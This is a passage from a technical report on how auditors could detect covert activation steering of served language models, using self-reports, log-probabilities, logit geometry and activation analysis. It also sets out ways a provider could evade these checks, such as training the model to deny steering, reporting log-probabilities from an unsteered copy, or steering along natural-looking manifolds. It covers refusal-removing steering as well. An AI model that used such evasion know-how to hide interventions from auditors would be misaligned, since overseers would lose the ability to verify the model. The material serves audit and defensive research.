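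A report is more useful when there is already reason to suspect steering. If other evidence had raised the probability of steering to 30%, a "yes" in the example would raise it to about 90%. This calculation assumes that the report is independent of the other evidence. If that evidence was a high intrusion rate, a hidden prompt could have caused both the intrusions and the "yes".

Asking the same model repeatedly may not reveal steering, because detection depends so much on the concept. A model steered towards "monuments" might answer no a hundred times. Asking the served model and a reference model the same question and comparing how often each answers yes gives better evidence. If the true rates were 20% and 1%, about 40 answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 430 in the earlier example of counting bridges. This would show that the two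 models differ, but a prompt could still be the cause, and some steered concepts would produce no difference.

### Why a provider can control the answer

All of this assumes that the provider lets the model answer freely. The provider could use the hidden prompt to instruct the model to deny any intervention, and could train it to do so more reliably. The experiments suggest this would be easy. Gemma's detection rate rose substantially when Macar and colleagues fine-tuned it to affirm that it has internal states, so training it to deny them would presumably lower the rate. Just requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma.

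A provider might also suppress reports without meaning to. Many companies train their models to say they have no thoughts or feelings, and some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in Lindsey's experiments. A model could therefore give the same denial whether or not its provider is honest.

Outsiders can't use most of the methods that improve reporting. Anyone can add an explanatory document to a prompt, but removing a refusal direction, fine-tuning the model or reading its middle layers requires control of the model or access to its activations. If the weights are published, an auditor could train a copy to detect steering, but the version the provider serves would still lack that training. Macar and colleagues advise even researchers with full access to treat a model's reports as an auxiliary signal.

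Conditional steering is harder to detect this way because a question about steering may not trigger it. A safeguard like the one first announced for Claude Fable 5 would act on requests about developing frontier models, but might not act on a question about the model's own state. The Qwen experiment suggests that an auditor could get round this by making a request that should trigger the steering, then asking about the steering in the next message. But the trace in that experiment was in the stored results from the first exchange. If the provider's software discards those results and processes the conversation again without steering, the only trace left is the text of the earlier answer, which the auditor can already read.

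## What can token log-probabilities reveal?

An auditor who can see token probabilities needs far fewer queries than one who sees only text, and can detect changes too small to notice in any answer. The model's last layer limits which sets of probabilities it can produce, and some interventions break those limits. Steering usually acts on a middle layer, which doesn't break them, so it appears only as a difference from a reference model. Routine updates, new hidden prompts and changes of hardware also cause such differences.

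### Why probabilities carry more information than text

A model turns its logits z into probabilities with p_i = e^(z_i) / Σe^(z_j). Taking logarithms gives log p_i = z_i − log Σe^(z_j), where the last term is the same for every token. It therefore cancels when the auditor subtracts one log-probability from another:

log p_i − log p_j = z_i − z_j

If steering raises this difference by 0.7, it doubles the odds of the first token against the second, because e^0.7 is about 2.

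Suppose "Golden" has a 1% chance of being the next word at some point in an answer, and steering raises this to 2%. An auditor with text-only access has to count how often each model produces the word. By the sample-size formula used earlier for intrusion rates, detecting the difference takes about 2,300 samples from each model. If steering raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, it takes about 235,000.

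With log-probability access, every query returns the probability itself, give or take some noise. The number of queries needed for each model is then about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where δ is the shift in log-probability and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a shift of 0.7 and noise of 0.3, three queries are enough. The rarity of the word doesn't enter the formula, so the same three queries would do for the 0.01% word, provided that its log-probability is no noisier. The comparison is a little unfair to text, because a long answer contains many places where "Golden" could appear, but the gap is still very large.

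Most services that return log-probabilities return only those of the few most likely tokens, and "Golden" won't be among them in the middle of a bread recipe. Some also have an option called logit bias, which lets a customer add a number B to the logits of chosen tokens. The auditor can use it to push "Golden" into the returned list and then undo the effect:

log p_i = log p_i′ − B − log p_t′ + log p_t

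Here t is the token that was most likely without the bias, and the primes mark values measured with the bias. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses this formula to recover the probability of every token in a model's vocabulary, a few tokens at a time.

An auditor who suspects a particular concept needs to check only a few words. They could measure the log-probabilities of "Golden", "bridge" and "fog" on a few dozen unrelated prompts, along with those of control words such as "violin", and compare the results with a reference model's. In the simplified theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering moves each word's logit in proportion to the word's association with the concept. A rise concentrated in related words would therefore suggest what the concept is, whereas compressed weights or new hardware should shift log-probabilities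 regardless of the words' meaning. However, a hidden prompt about bridges could produce much the same pattern as steering.

### Detecting any change from a single token

An auditor with no concept in mind can test for changes of every kind at once. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. They repeat this several times for each of two versions of the service, average the log-probability of each token, and calculate

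S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability in version 1 − mean log-probability in version 2|

If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, they give it the lowest log-probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher. They test whether S could have arisen by chance by shuffling labels, as in the MMD test described earlier.

Repeating the request is necessary because it doesn't always return the same log-probabilities. Servers process requests in batches, so other customers' traffic slightly affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different machines. Over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" fluctuated around steady averages.

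To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark, TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with or without LoRA, on one example per step. Others have between 0.1% and all of their weights removed, or random noise added to every weight. The researchers applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared three tests. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1.

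| Test | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Whole answers, using the method of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, the smallest share tried, while the test on whole answers was reliable only once half had been removed. All three tests struggled with LoRA, probably because the benchmark's LoRA updates were so small. After one step, LoRA had moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. A company that used LoRA to change a model's behaviour noticeably would have to make a much larger update.

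TinyChange doesn't include activation steering, so these figures don't measure how well the test would detect it. The test is still likely to detect strong steering applied to every token, because adding a vector half as long as the residual vector, as Louapre did, would very probably change the log-probabilities after "x" more than one small fine-tuning step does.

However, a test on the first output token alone would miss steering applied only to the tokens the model generates, because the model computes the first token's probabilities while processing the end of the prompt. Asking for several tokens and comparing the probabilities of the later ones could detect this steering, as long as both versions had written the same text up to that point.

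Chauvin and colleagues also ran the test on live services. They queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly.

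The live test was much less sensitive than the laboratory version. Without confirmed cases to check against, the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual variation. A change that doubled or halved the probability of every listed token would have an S of about 0.7, so they would not have reported it. They also compared each 24 hours of data with the previous 24 hours, so they might have missed steering that a provider strengthened gradually.

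### Near-ties as a substitute for log-probabilities

Many services return no log-probabilities, but an auditor can get similar sensitivity from text by choosing prompts carefully. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts after which the two most likely next tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

The method relies on low temperature. The serving software divides the logits by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first leads the second by g, the probability of the first is

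p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

Suppose a change to the model moves g from 0 to 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the split between the tokens goes from 50–50 to 55–45, which takes many samples to detect. At 0.1, it goes to 88–12. But if the first token already leads by 3, the model picks it practically every time at a temperature of 0.1, before and after the change, so the auditor learns nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove a more general result. As the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to nearly all small changes grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and otherwise falls to zero.

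Exact ties are fairly common in practice because of limited numerical precision and fluctuations between requests, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find ties, the researchers send random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that don't always get the same answer. This produced at least one usable prompt for about three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. To check for a change later, they send five of these prompts three times each and compare the answers with 50 earlier answers to each prompt.

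In laboratory tests on an extended version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks at about $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. The best competing text-only method had an AUC of 0.61 at the same price. Like the log-probability test, the method has been tried on fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, but not on activation steering.

Steering would presumably break many ties between tokens, because it rarely moves two logits by exactly the same amount. But a broken tie after a random prompt would reveal nothing about the steered concept. An auditor who suspected a particular concept could look for prompts on which a word related to it ties with an unrelated one, such as a question about famous bridges that gets "Golden" half the time and "Brooklyn" the other half. Steering towards the Golden Gate Bridge should break such ties in favour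 of "Golden", while an unrelated update should break them in either direction.

### Which logits can a model produce?

The tests so far compare two versions of a service. It is also possible to check whether a single output could have come from a given model at all, because the last step of a transformer is so simple:

z = W · N(h)

Here h is the residual vector after the last layer, N is a normalisation step that rescales it, and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If h has d numbers, W has d columns, and every possible logit vector z is a weighted sum of those columns. The logits therefore lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions, as Finlayson and colleagues point out. For Llama 3 70B, this is an 8,192-dimensional subspace of a 128,256-dimensional space, so the model can produce almost none of the possible lists of 128,256 numbers.

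Log-probabilities are enough to check this. They differ from the logits only by a constant subtracted from every token, so subtracting the average from each gives the same vector:

z_i − mean(z) = log p_i − mean(log p)

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, examine a stricter condition, which comes from the normalisation. In the common RMS version, the model divides h by the root mean square of its entries to get a vector u, then multiplies each entry of u by a learned number. Whatever h was, the squares of the entries of u add up to d, so u always lies on a sphere. Multiplying by the learned numbers and by W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipsoid inside the subspace. If A stands for both multiplications together, so that z = Au, and A⁺ is the matrix that recovers u from z, the condition is

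‖A⁺z‖² = d

Models that use the other common method, layer normalisation, also produce an ellipsoid, with one dimension fewer and possibly a different centre.

### Three places to intervene

A tiny model with d = 2 and three tokens shows what these conditions catch. Let the rows of W be (2, 0) for "butter", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 1) for "Eiffel", and leave out the learned multipliers. For u = (a, b), the logits are 2a, b and a + b. They always satisfy two equations:

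- "Eiffel" = "butter" / 2 + "Paris" (the subspace, here a plane)
- ("butter" / 2)² + "Paris"² = 2 (the ellipsoid, here an ellipse)

Suppose the last layer produces h = (1, 1). Its root mean square is 1, so u is also (1, 1), and "butter" and "Eiffel" tie. A provider who wants the model to mention the Eiffel Tower more often could intervene at three points.

| Intervention | Logits of "butter", "Paris", "Eiffel" | In the subspace? | On the ellipsoid? |
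|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Add 1 to the logit of "Eiffel" | 2, 1, 3 | No | No |
| Add (0, 1) after normalisation | 2, 2, 3 | Yes | No |
| Add (0, 6) before normalisation | 0.4, 1.4, 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

All three interventions put "Eiffel" ahead of "butter" by 1 to 1.2, so they would have similar effects on the text. (With only three tokens, the subspace check needs the raw logits, because any three log-probabilities would fit the subspace. The ellipsoid check works with log-probabilities even here. In a model with a realistic vocabulary, log-probabilities are enough for both checks.)

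Adding a bias directly to the logits keeps them in the subspace only if the bias itself lies there. A bias on a few chosen tokens practically never does, because it would have to equal Wu for some vector u that gives zero for every other token in the vocabulary, and normally only the zero vector does that. A provider could avoid detection by choosing a bias in the subspace, which is equivalent to adding a vector after the normalisation.

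Adding a vector v after the normalisation gives W(N(h) + v) = z + Wv. The logits stay in the subspace but shift by the same amount, Wv, on every prompt. The whole ellipsoid moves, and outputs no longer lie on the original one. An auditor with reference log-probabilities for the same text could find this shift without calculating the ellipsoid, by checking whether the difference between the two models is the same on every prompt.

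A vector added before the normalisation, at any layer, passes both checks because the normalisation puts every h back on the sphere. Researchers nearly always steer in the middle layers, and Anthropic amplified the bridge feature in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, so even perfect geometric checks would have missed the steering in Golden Gate Claude. An auditor can detect such steering only by comparing the served model's log-probabilities with those of a reference model on the same text. The difference would vary from prompt to prompt, as it would if the hidden prompt had changed.

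### What the geometric checks are good for

The checks can still rule out some explanations. Two different models practically never share a subspace, and training that changes a model's W also changes its subspace. Finlayson and colleagues compared versions of the small open model Pythia-70m saved at different points in its training, and found that an output from one version fit that version's subspace but not those of the versions just before and after it. The ellipsoid is harder to imitate. In the 2025 paper, Finlayson and colleagues altered outputs from four open models to fit each other's subspaces, and the ellipsoid still identified the true source by a margin of several orders of magnitude. It also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

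If a service's log-probabilities have changed but still fit the old subspace, Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the provider has probably changed the hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model, leaving W unchanged. Steering is another possible cause, though the paper doesn't discuss it. If the subspace has moved, full fine-tuning or a different model is more likely. In either case, it's impossible to tell from outputs alone which of the remaining causes is the right one.

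Neither check requires the auditor to know the prompt. A hidden prompt spoils a direct comparison between a commercial service and a local copy of the same weights, but it can't change the subspace or the ellipsoid. The auditor can therefore confirm that the service uses the expected last layer before trying to explain why its answers differ.

The subspace check requires the log-probabilities of at least d + 2 tokens for a single output, where d is the model's width. It estimates d numbers for the position in the subspace and one for the missing constant, so any shorter list will always fit. A model that is 4,096 wide therefore needs at least 4,098 log-probabilities. If the service returns 20 at a time, collecting them takes about 220 queries with logit bias and is impossible without it.

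The ellipsoid still gives a weaker test when only a short list of logits is available. Finlayson and colleagues note that such a list, if it comes from the true model, must fall inside the ellipsoid's projection onto those tokens. A list outside the projection can't have come from that model, but falling inside is only weak evidence that it did.

If the weights are published, the auditor can calculate the ellipsoid from them. For a closed model, the auditor would have to reconstruct it from at least d(d + 3)/2 outputs, where d is the model's width, or about 8.4 million outputs for a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters, at 2025 prices. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipsoid to the larger model's outputs would then take thousands of years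 of computing. In practice, the provider of a closed model would have to give the last layer's parameters to the auditor or a trusted third party.

### Access to the probabilities

Auditors often can't get log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, returned them. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure gave them for the top 5 tokens, xAI for the top 8 and other providers for the top 20. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider to offer log-probabilities, though Chauvin and colleagues also got them from xAI. Neither paper reports getting any from Anthropic, so outsiders probably couldn't have used these tests on Claude Fable 5, even if they had known which requests the safeguard affected.

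OpenAI has restricted access over time. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used log-probabilities and logit bias to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. Such restrictions protect a company's weights from theft, but they also keep auditors from checking those weights.

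Users report further limits on newer models. According to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, OpenAI's service typically rejects requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5 models with a message that reasoning models don't support them. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning turned off, but not when also requesting answers in a fixed data format. An auditor may therefore be able to test a model only in a mode that most customers don't use.

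A service may also report log-probabilities other than the ones it uses to choose tokens. One participant in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that OpenAI calculates the reported values separately to hide some information. This is speculation, but a provider that wanted to hide steering could run an unsteered copy of the model and report its log-probabilities. The auditor can test for this by sampling the token at the same position many times at temperature 1 and comparing the frequencies with the reported probabilities. About 200 samples would usually be enough to distinguish a true probability of 60% from a reported 50%. Small discrepancies, or any that affect only rare words, would be as hard to detect as they are in text.

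### Noise, capping and routine updates

Even untampered log-probabilities are imprecise, so no real output fits the subspace or the ellipsoid exactly. The normalisation formula includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, which puts outputs slightly inside the ellipsoid, though Finlayson and colleagues found the effect very small in large models. Errors in collecting outputs can matter more. When they measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo from nearly 6,000 outputs, they got about 4,600 but guessed that the true figure was 4,096 and that a few hundred corrupted outputs had inflated it. The auditor therefore has to measure how far ordinary outputs deviate before deciding that one doesn't fit, and a very small logit bias could go undetected within that margin.

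Some models cap their logits, for example by replacing each logit z with c · tanh(z / c), which keeps every value between −c and c. This bends the subspace into a curved surface, so an unsteered model would fail the check. An auditor who knows c can undo the capping on raw logits. With log-probabilities, they would also have to estimate the constant subtracted from the logits, because the capping happens before the subtraction.

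Providers may also disguise the geometry to protect their weights from theft. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to the logits, or adding extra dimensions to W, filled with random numbers too small to affect the answers. An output outside the expected subspace could therefore come from one of these defences.

The biggest obstacle for the change tests is how often services change. Chauvin and colleagues found that the average endpoint changed 0.86 times a year, even with a threshold that ignored small shifts. An auditor watching 100 such endpoints would get about 86 alerts a year, and presumably more with a more sensitive test. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints with border inputs for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. For one of the eight, the provider's public changelog showed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters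 to an entirely different model with 14 billion.

The tests are meant to react to all of these events. Chauvin and colleagues count a switch to new graphics processors as a change worth reporting, because it can affect whether research is reproducible. For an auditor looking for steering, it is a false positive. Comparing a service with a local copy of the weights makes false positives more likely, because the two nearly always run on different hardware and software, which almost guarantees a statistically significant difference. The auditor therefore again needs a tolerance based on honest hosts, and has to check whether the words that gained probability share a subject.

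## What can be seen in the model's activations?

An auditor who has access to the served model's activations and a copy of the unsteered weights can detect almost any steering. They run the served text through their copy and subtract its activations from those of the served model. The first layer with a difference is the one the provider steered, and the pattern of differences shows what kind of steering it was. Without a trusted reference model, the auditor can only look for activations that seem abnormal. No published figures appear to exist on how often this would catch a steered model or wrongly flag an unsteered one.

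### Recomputing the activations

For the same text, steering at one layer does not affect the layers below it. If a provider steers layer 20 of a 40-layer model, the served activations match the auditor's up to layer 19 and differ from layer 20 onward. For this comparison, the auditor needs every token the model processed, including any hidden prompt and retrieved text. If some are missing, the activations for later tokens will differ starting at the first layer, because they depend on the earlier tokens.

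At the steered layer, the difference equals what the provider added. Additive steering at constant strength adds the same vector, αv, at every token. Clamping adds (c − f(x))d, which always lies along the direction d but shrinks as the feature's natural value rises. In the earlier bridge example, the difference falls from 10 on the bread recipe to 8 on the name of the bridge. If the auditor plots the size of this difference against the feature's natural value, measured on their own copy, they get a straight line with a slope of −1 and an intercept of c, the clamped value.

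Other kinds of steering leave other patterns.

| Difference at the steered layer | Intervention it suggests |
|---|---|
| The same vector on every token | Additive steering at constant strength, or the same vector stored in the weights as a bias |
| One direction, shrinking one for one as a feature's natural value rises | Clamping |
| One direction, with a size that varies in some other way | Steering with a strength computed for each token |
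| One direction, but only where activations would have left a set range | Activation capping |
| A difference on some requests and none on others | Conditional steering |

Differences in the layers above are harder to interpret. Rivera and Africa added concept vectors at layer 28 of the Gemma model that they had fine-tuned to detect steering, and followed the resulting differences through the later layers. They compared these with the average difference in the last layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For 18 new concepts, the similarity rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at the last layer, so the vectors for different concepts had turned towards a common direction. Rescaling the original steering vector predicted the final difference poorly, with a similarity of 0.44. An auditor who received only last-layer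 activations would therefore know that something had changed but couldn't read the steering vector directly from the difference.

The auditor can also check each layer separately, by recomputing it from the served activations of the layer below:

e = h_served(next layer) − [h_served + F(h_served)]

Here F is the layer's own correction, computed from the served activations of all the tokens so far. The error e is close to zero wherever the model ran normally, so a second intervention at a higher layer would be distinguishable from the effects of the first. Recomputing one layer at a time also keeps numerical errors from building up.

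Some numerical error is unavoidable. Many services run models in bfloat16, a format that rounds each number by up to about 0.4%. Batching and hardware also affect activations, as they do log-probabilities. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, got exact matches between runs when a model processed inputs one at a time, but not in batches. If the provider serves compressed weights, the auditor has to use the same compressed copy, or small differences will appear at every layer.

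This noise is tiny compared with steering as strong as Louapre's. Even a much weaker vector should be detectable if the auditor averages the differences over many tokens. Rounding errors point in different directions on different tokens, so they mostly cancel, while a constant vector remains. If the errors are independent and amount to 1% of the activation's length on each token, averaging over 10,000 tokens reduces them to 0.01%. Different software could cause systematic errors that do not cancel, so the auditor should first measure the differences between honest hosts. Nobody seems to have published error rates for this test on a commercial service.

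### Lengths and features that never switch off

A provider might let an auditor record activations from a closed model but refuse to hand over its weights. The auditor then has to judge from the activations alone whether they look natural.

The simplest check is to measure the length of the residual vector, but it is weak. Adding a steering vector half as long as the residual vector, and at right angles to it, increases the length by only 12%, because √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. Adding one a tenth as long increases it by 0.5%. Natural lengths vary far more than that. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of how models decide whether to use tools, steering needed a proportionally larger strength in one setting because the average activation there was much longer than in the others. Any threshold would have to be specific to the model and the layer.

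An autoencoder gives a better check for clamping. Very few features are normally active on any one token, so a feature for bridges that is strongly active on every token of a bread recipe would be very suspicious. If the feature were clamped, its value would also hardly vary from token to token.

The clamped feature's measured value would still vary a little, because a feature's value is zero whenever the encoder's raw score for it is zero or below. Suppose the bridge feature's raw score ranges from −1 to 0 on ordinary text, and adding the feature's direction d raises it by 1. Clamping the feature at 10 adds 10 to all of these scores, so encoding the result gives values from 9 to 10. On the name of the bridge, where the natural value is 2, clamping adds 8 and the encoder gives exactly 10. Additive steering at the same strength would give values from 9 to 12. The auditor should therefore look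 for a feature with a high minimum and a narrow range, not a constant value.

To run this check, the auditor needs an autoencoder that is for the right layer and includes the clamped feature, and must know which features are always active in unsteered models. The check has no published false positive rate.

### Distance from normal activations

An auditor with no suspect feature can measure how far an activation is from normal. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

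D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of normal activations, and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how those variations are related. The formula gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations normally vary little. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 5 is half a standard deviation in the first and ten standard deviations in the second.

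*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this distance in a filter for unsafe prompts. It calculates one average for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, then flags any prompt that is too far from both. It is meant to find unfamiliar prompts, so its results don't show how well the method would detect steering.

Rivera and Africa give a formula for the best possible test when the auditor already knows the steering vector v and the activations follow a bell curve. The test calculates

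s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ(x))

and reports steering if s is above a threshold. Here h′ is the served activation and μ(x) is the activation expected for this particular text. The chance of detection depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which compares the steering with normal variation. With a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives these detection rates for a single token:

| SNR | Detection rate |
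|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

These rates are theoretical. Rivera and Africa used the formula to explain why their fine-tuned Gemma model detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5 but 94% at a strength of 2. They did not use it to build an external detector. Using more tokens would help. If the tokens were independent, 100 with an SNR of 0.3 each would be as informative as one with an SNR of 3, but neighbouring tokens are related, so the real gain would be smaller.

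The formula also shows why a reference model makes steering easier to detect. An auditor who can recompute the activations knows μ(x) almost exactly, and the only remaining variation is numerical noise, so even weak steering has a very high SNR. Without a reference, the auditor has to replace μ(x) with an average over many texts, and ordinary differences between texts count as noise.

Not knowing the direction costs a lot too. Under the same assumptions, this is the SNR needed for a 50% chance of detection from one token, with a 1% false positive rate overall:

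| What the auditor knows about the direction | SNR needed |
|---|---|
| The exact direction | 2.3 |
| One of 34 million autoencoder features | 6.2 |
| Nothing, in a model 4,096 numbers wide | 14.6 |

The last row uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adds up deviations in all 4,096 dimensions, so normal variation in 4,095 of them hides the deviation along the steered direction. Testing millions of candidate features separately is much more sensitive if the steered feature is among them.

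The auditor must also get μ, the average activation, from somewhere other than the service under test. An added vector shifts the average activation but not the variation around it. If the auditor calculates μ from activations that the provider has already steered, μ includes the shift and every distance from it looks normal.

### Does steering have to look abnormal?

Effective steering may often be large compared with the natural changes in a model's activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the changes that occur when a model goes from one task to another. Effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model, while steering at the natural scale did very little. This is encouraging for an auditor, but the evidence covers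 only two selected combinations of model and task.

Other steering can stay within the normal range. Braun shows that adding an averaged steering vector to examples without a behaviour shifts their mean activation to match that of examples with the behaviour. The two groups' activations also have a similar spread, so the steered activations look natural along the steering direction. The combination of activation and text is abnormal, such as a bread recipe whose activations resemble those of an article about bridges. A test that uses only activations would miss this.

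A provider can also aim for normal-looking activations, as the method by Vogels and colleagues does. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that moves activations along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. In simple tasks, such as naming the day four days after Monday, this method produced more natural outputs than steering in a straight line did.

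A classifier trained on examples of steering might do better than a distance, but there is little direct evidence. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trained simple linear classifiers on single steered activations to predict whether steering would succeed, not whether it had occurred. On concepts from the training data, the best classifier did about as well as the paper's main method, which uses differences between steered and unsteered activations across several tokens and layers. An auditor without a reference model can't calculate those differences.

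### Can a prompt produce the same activations?

If steering creates activations that no prompt could produce, an auditor might be able to prove steering without knowing the hidden prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost surely does create such activations. In a given model, each prompt produces one set of activations. There are only finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of producing another.

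The proof treats the distance between a steered activation and another prompt's natural activation as a smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or for a negligible fraction of them, so it's enough to construct one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues do this for vectors made by averaging contrasting examples. They also show that a vector chosen to force a match at one token would almost certainly fail to produce a match at the next. The theorem assumes that the model's internal functions are smooth and its initial weights were random. It covers vectors added at every token, but not clamping.

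Their main experiment used an existing algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens one by one in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This works because later tokens can't affect the activations at earlier positions. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, SipIt needs at most 1.28 million attempts, compared with about 10⁵¹ possible prompts.

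SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. The experiment used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and only ten prompts for each of two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an evil persona. A compressed version of the Llama model gave similar results.

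When Mishra and colleagues accepted the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they usually recovered the original prompt exactly. An auditor who has the weights and the activations but not the hidden prompt could recover the prompt this way, recompute its natural activations and subtract them, which would leave the steering vector. The researchers didn't test this, and a stronger vector or a larger model might make the closest token less reliable.

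SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more, the small Llama model began to comply, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. In another test, the model copied a steered answer word for word on request, and its activations still didn't match. Identical text can therefore come from different activations, although a few failed attempts don't rule out a prompt that would come close.

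### Why the theorem gives no threshold

The theorem is about exact matches, which a practical detector can't require because numerical noise prevents even an unsteered service from exactly matching the auditor's recomputation. The theorem shows that the distance between steered and natural activations is greater than zero but not how large it is, and it applies equally to a steering vector far too small to affect any answer. To set a threshold, the auditor would need to know how large the distances are for unsteered services and for services steered strongly enough to affect answers.

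Mishra and colleagues had to choose such a rule. When they processed inputs in batches, they counted a token as a match if its distance was about a tenth of the next best token's. This worked in their experiments, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. They leave the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered activation for future work. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them.

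### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool whose descriptions would be easier for an auditor to read than lists of features. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

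The purpose was to find things that a model represents but does not say, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning that language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Descriptions from a model with a clamped bridge feature might similarly mention bridges at every token of a recipe. But Anthropic traced the language problem to faulty training data, so a persistent concept isn't proof of steering.

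In one test, the researchers steered the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the awareness measured from the tool's descriptions changed as they had predicted. They knew which concept they were changing, so the test doesn't show how often the tool would reveal a steered concept they didn't already know about.

Individual descriptions often contain false claims about the text. For example, one named a Korean historical work that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Constant steering should produce this kind of recurring theme. However, the tool rescales every activation to the same length before describing it, so it can't show that one was unusually long. The steering vector could also be in the part of the activation that the tool fails to reproduce.

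The closest figure to a false positive rate comes from a test for evaluation awareness. The researchers examined 50 random tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if the description of any one token mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code conversations, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. An auditor searching for bridges could similarly get false positives from conversations about travel or engineering.

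### Scanning for altered safety training

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a scanner called AMS on 14 models with published weights. AMS looks for changes to the weights that weaken a model's safety training. It records activations for 16 pairs of similar requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse, and finds the direction that separates the two groups' averages. It then calculates

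separation = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the groups' average positions along that direction and σ is their typical spread. Safety training usually makes the separation large, so a small value suggests that someone has removed or damaged it.

AMS classified 10 of the 14 models correctly when Messenger set the thresholds for each model using only the other 13. With so few models, the true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. Two of the four errors may reflect poor labels, because AMS rated those models as unsafe and they complied with more than 90% of harmful requests. AMS clearly missed the other two, a Gemma model and a Llama model that had both been altered to remove refusals. They had normal separations of 4.54 and 5.45 but complied with nearly every harmful request. The measurements are also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the pairs, 26 of 42 confidence intervals included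 the main threshold of 3.5.

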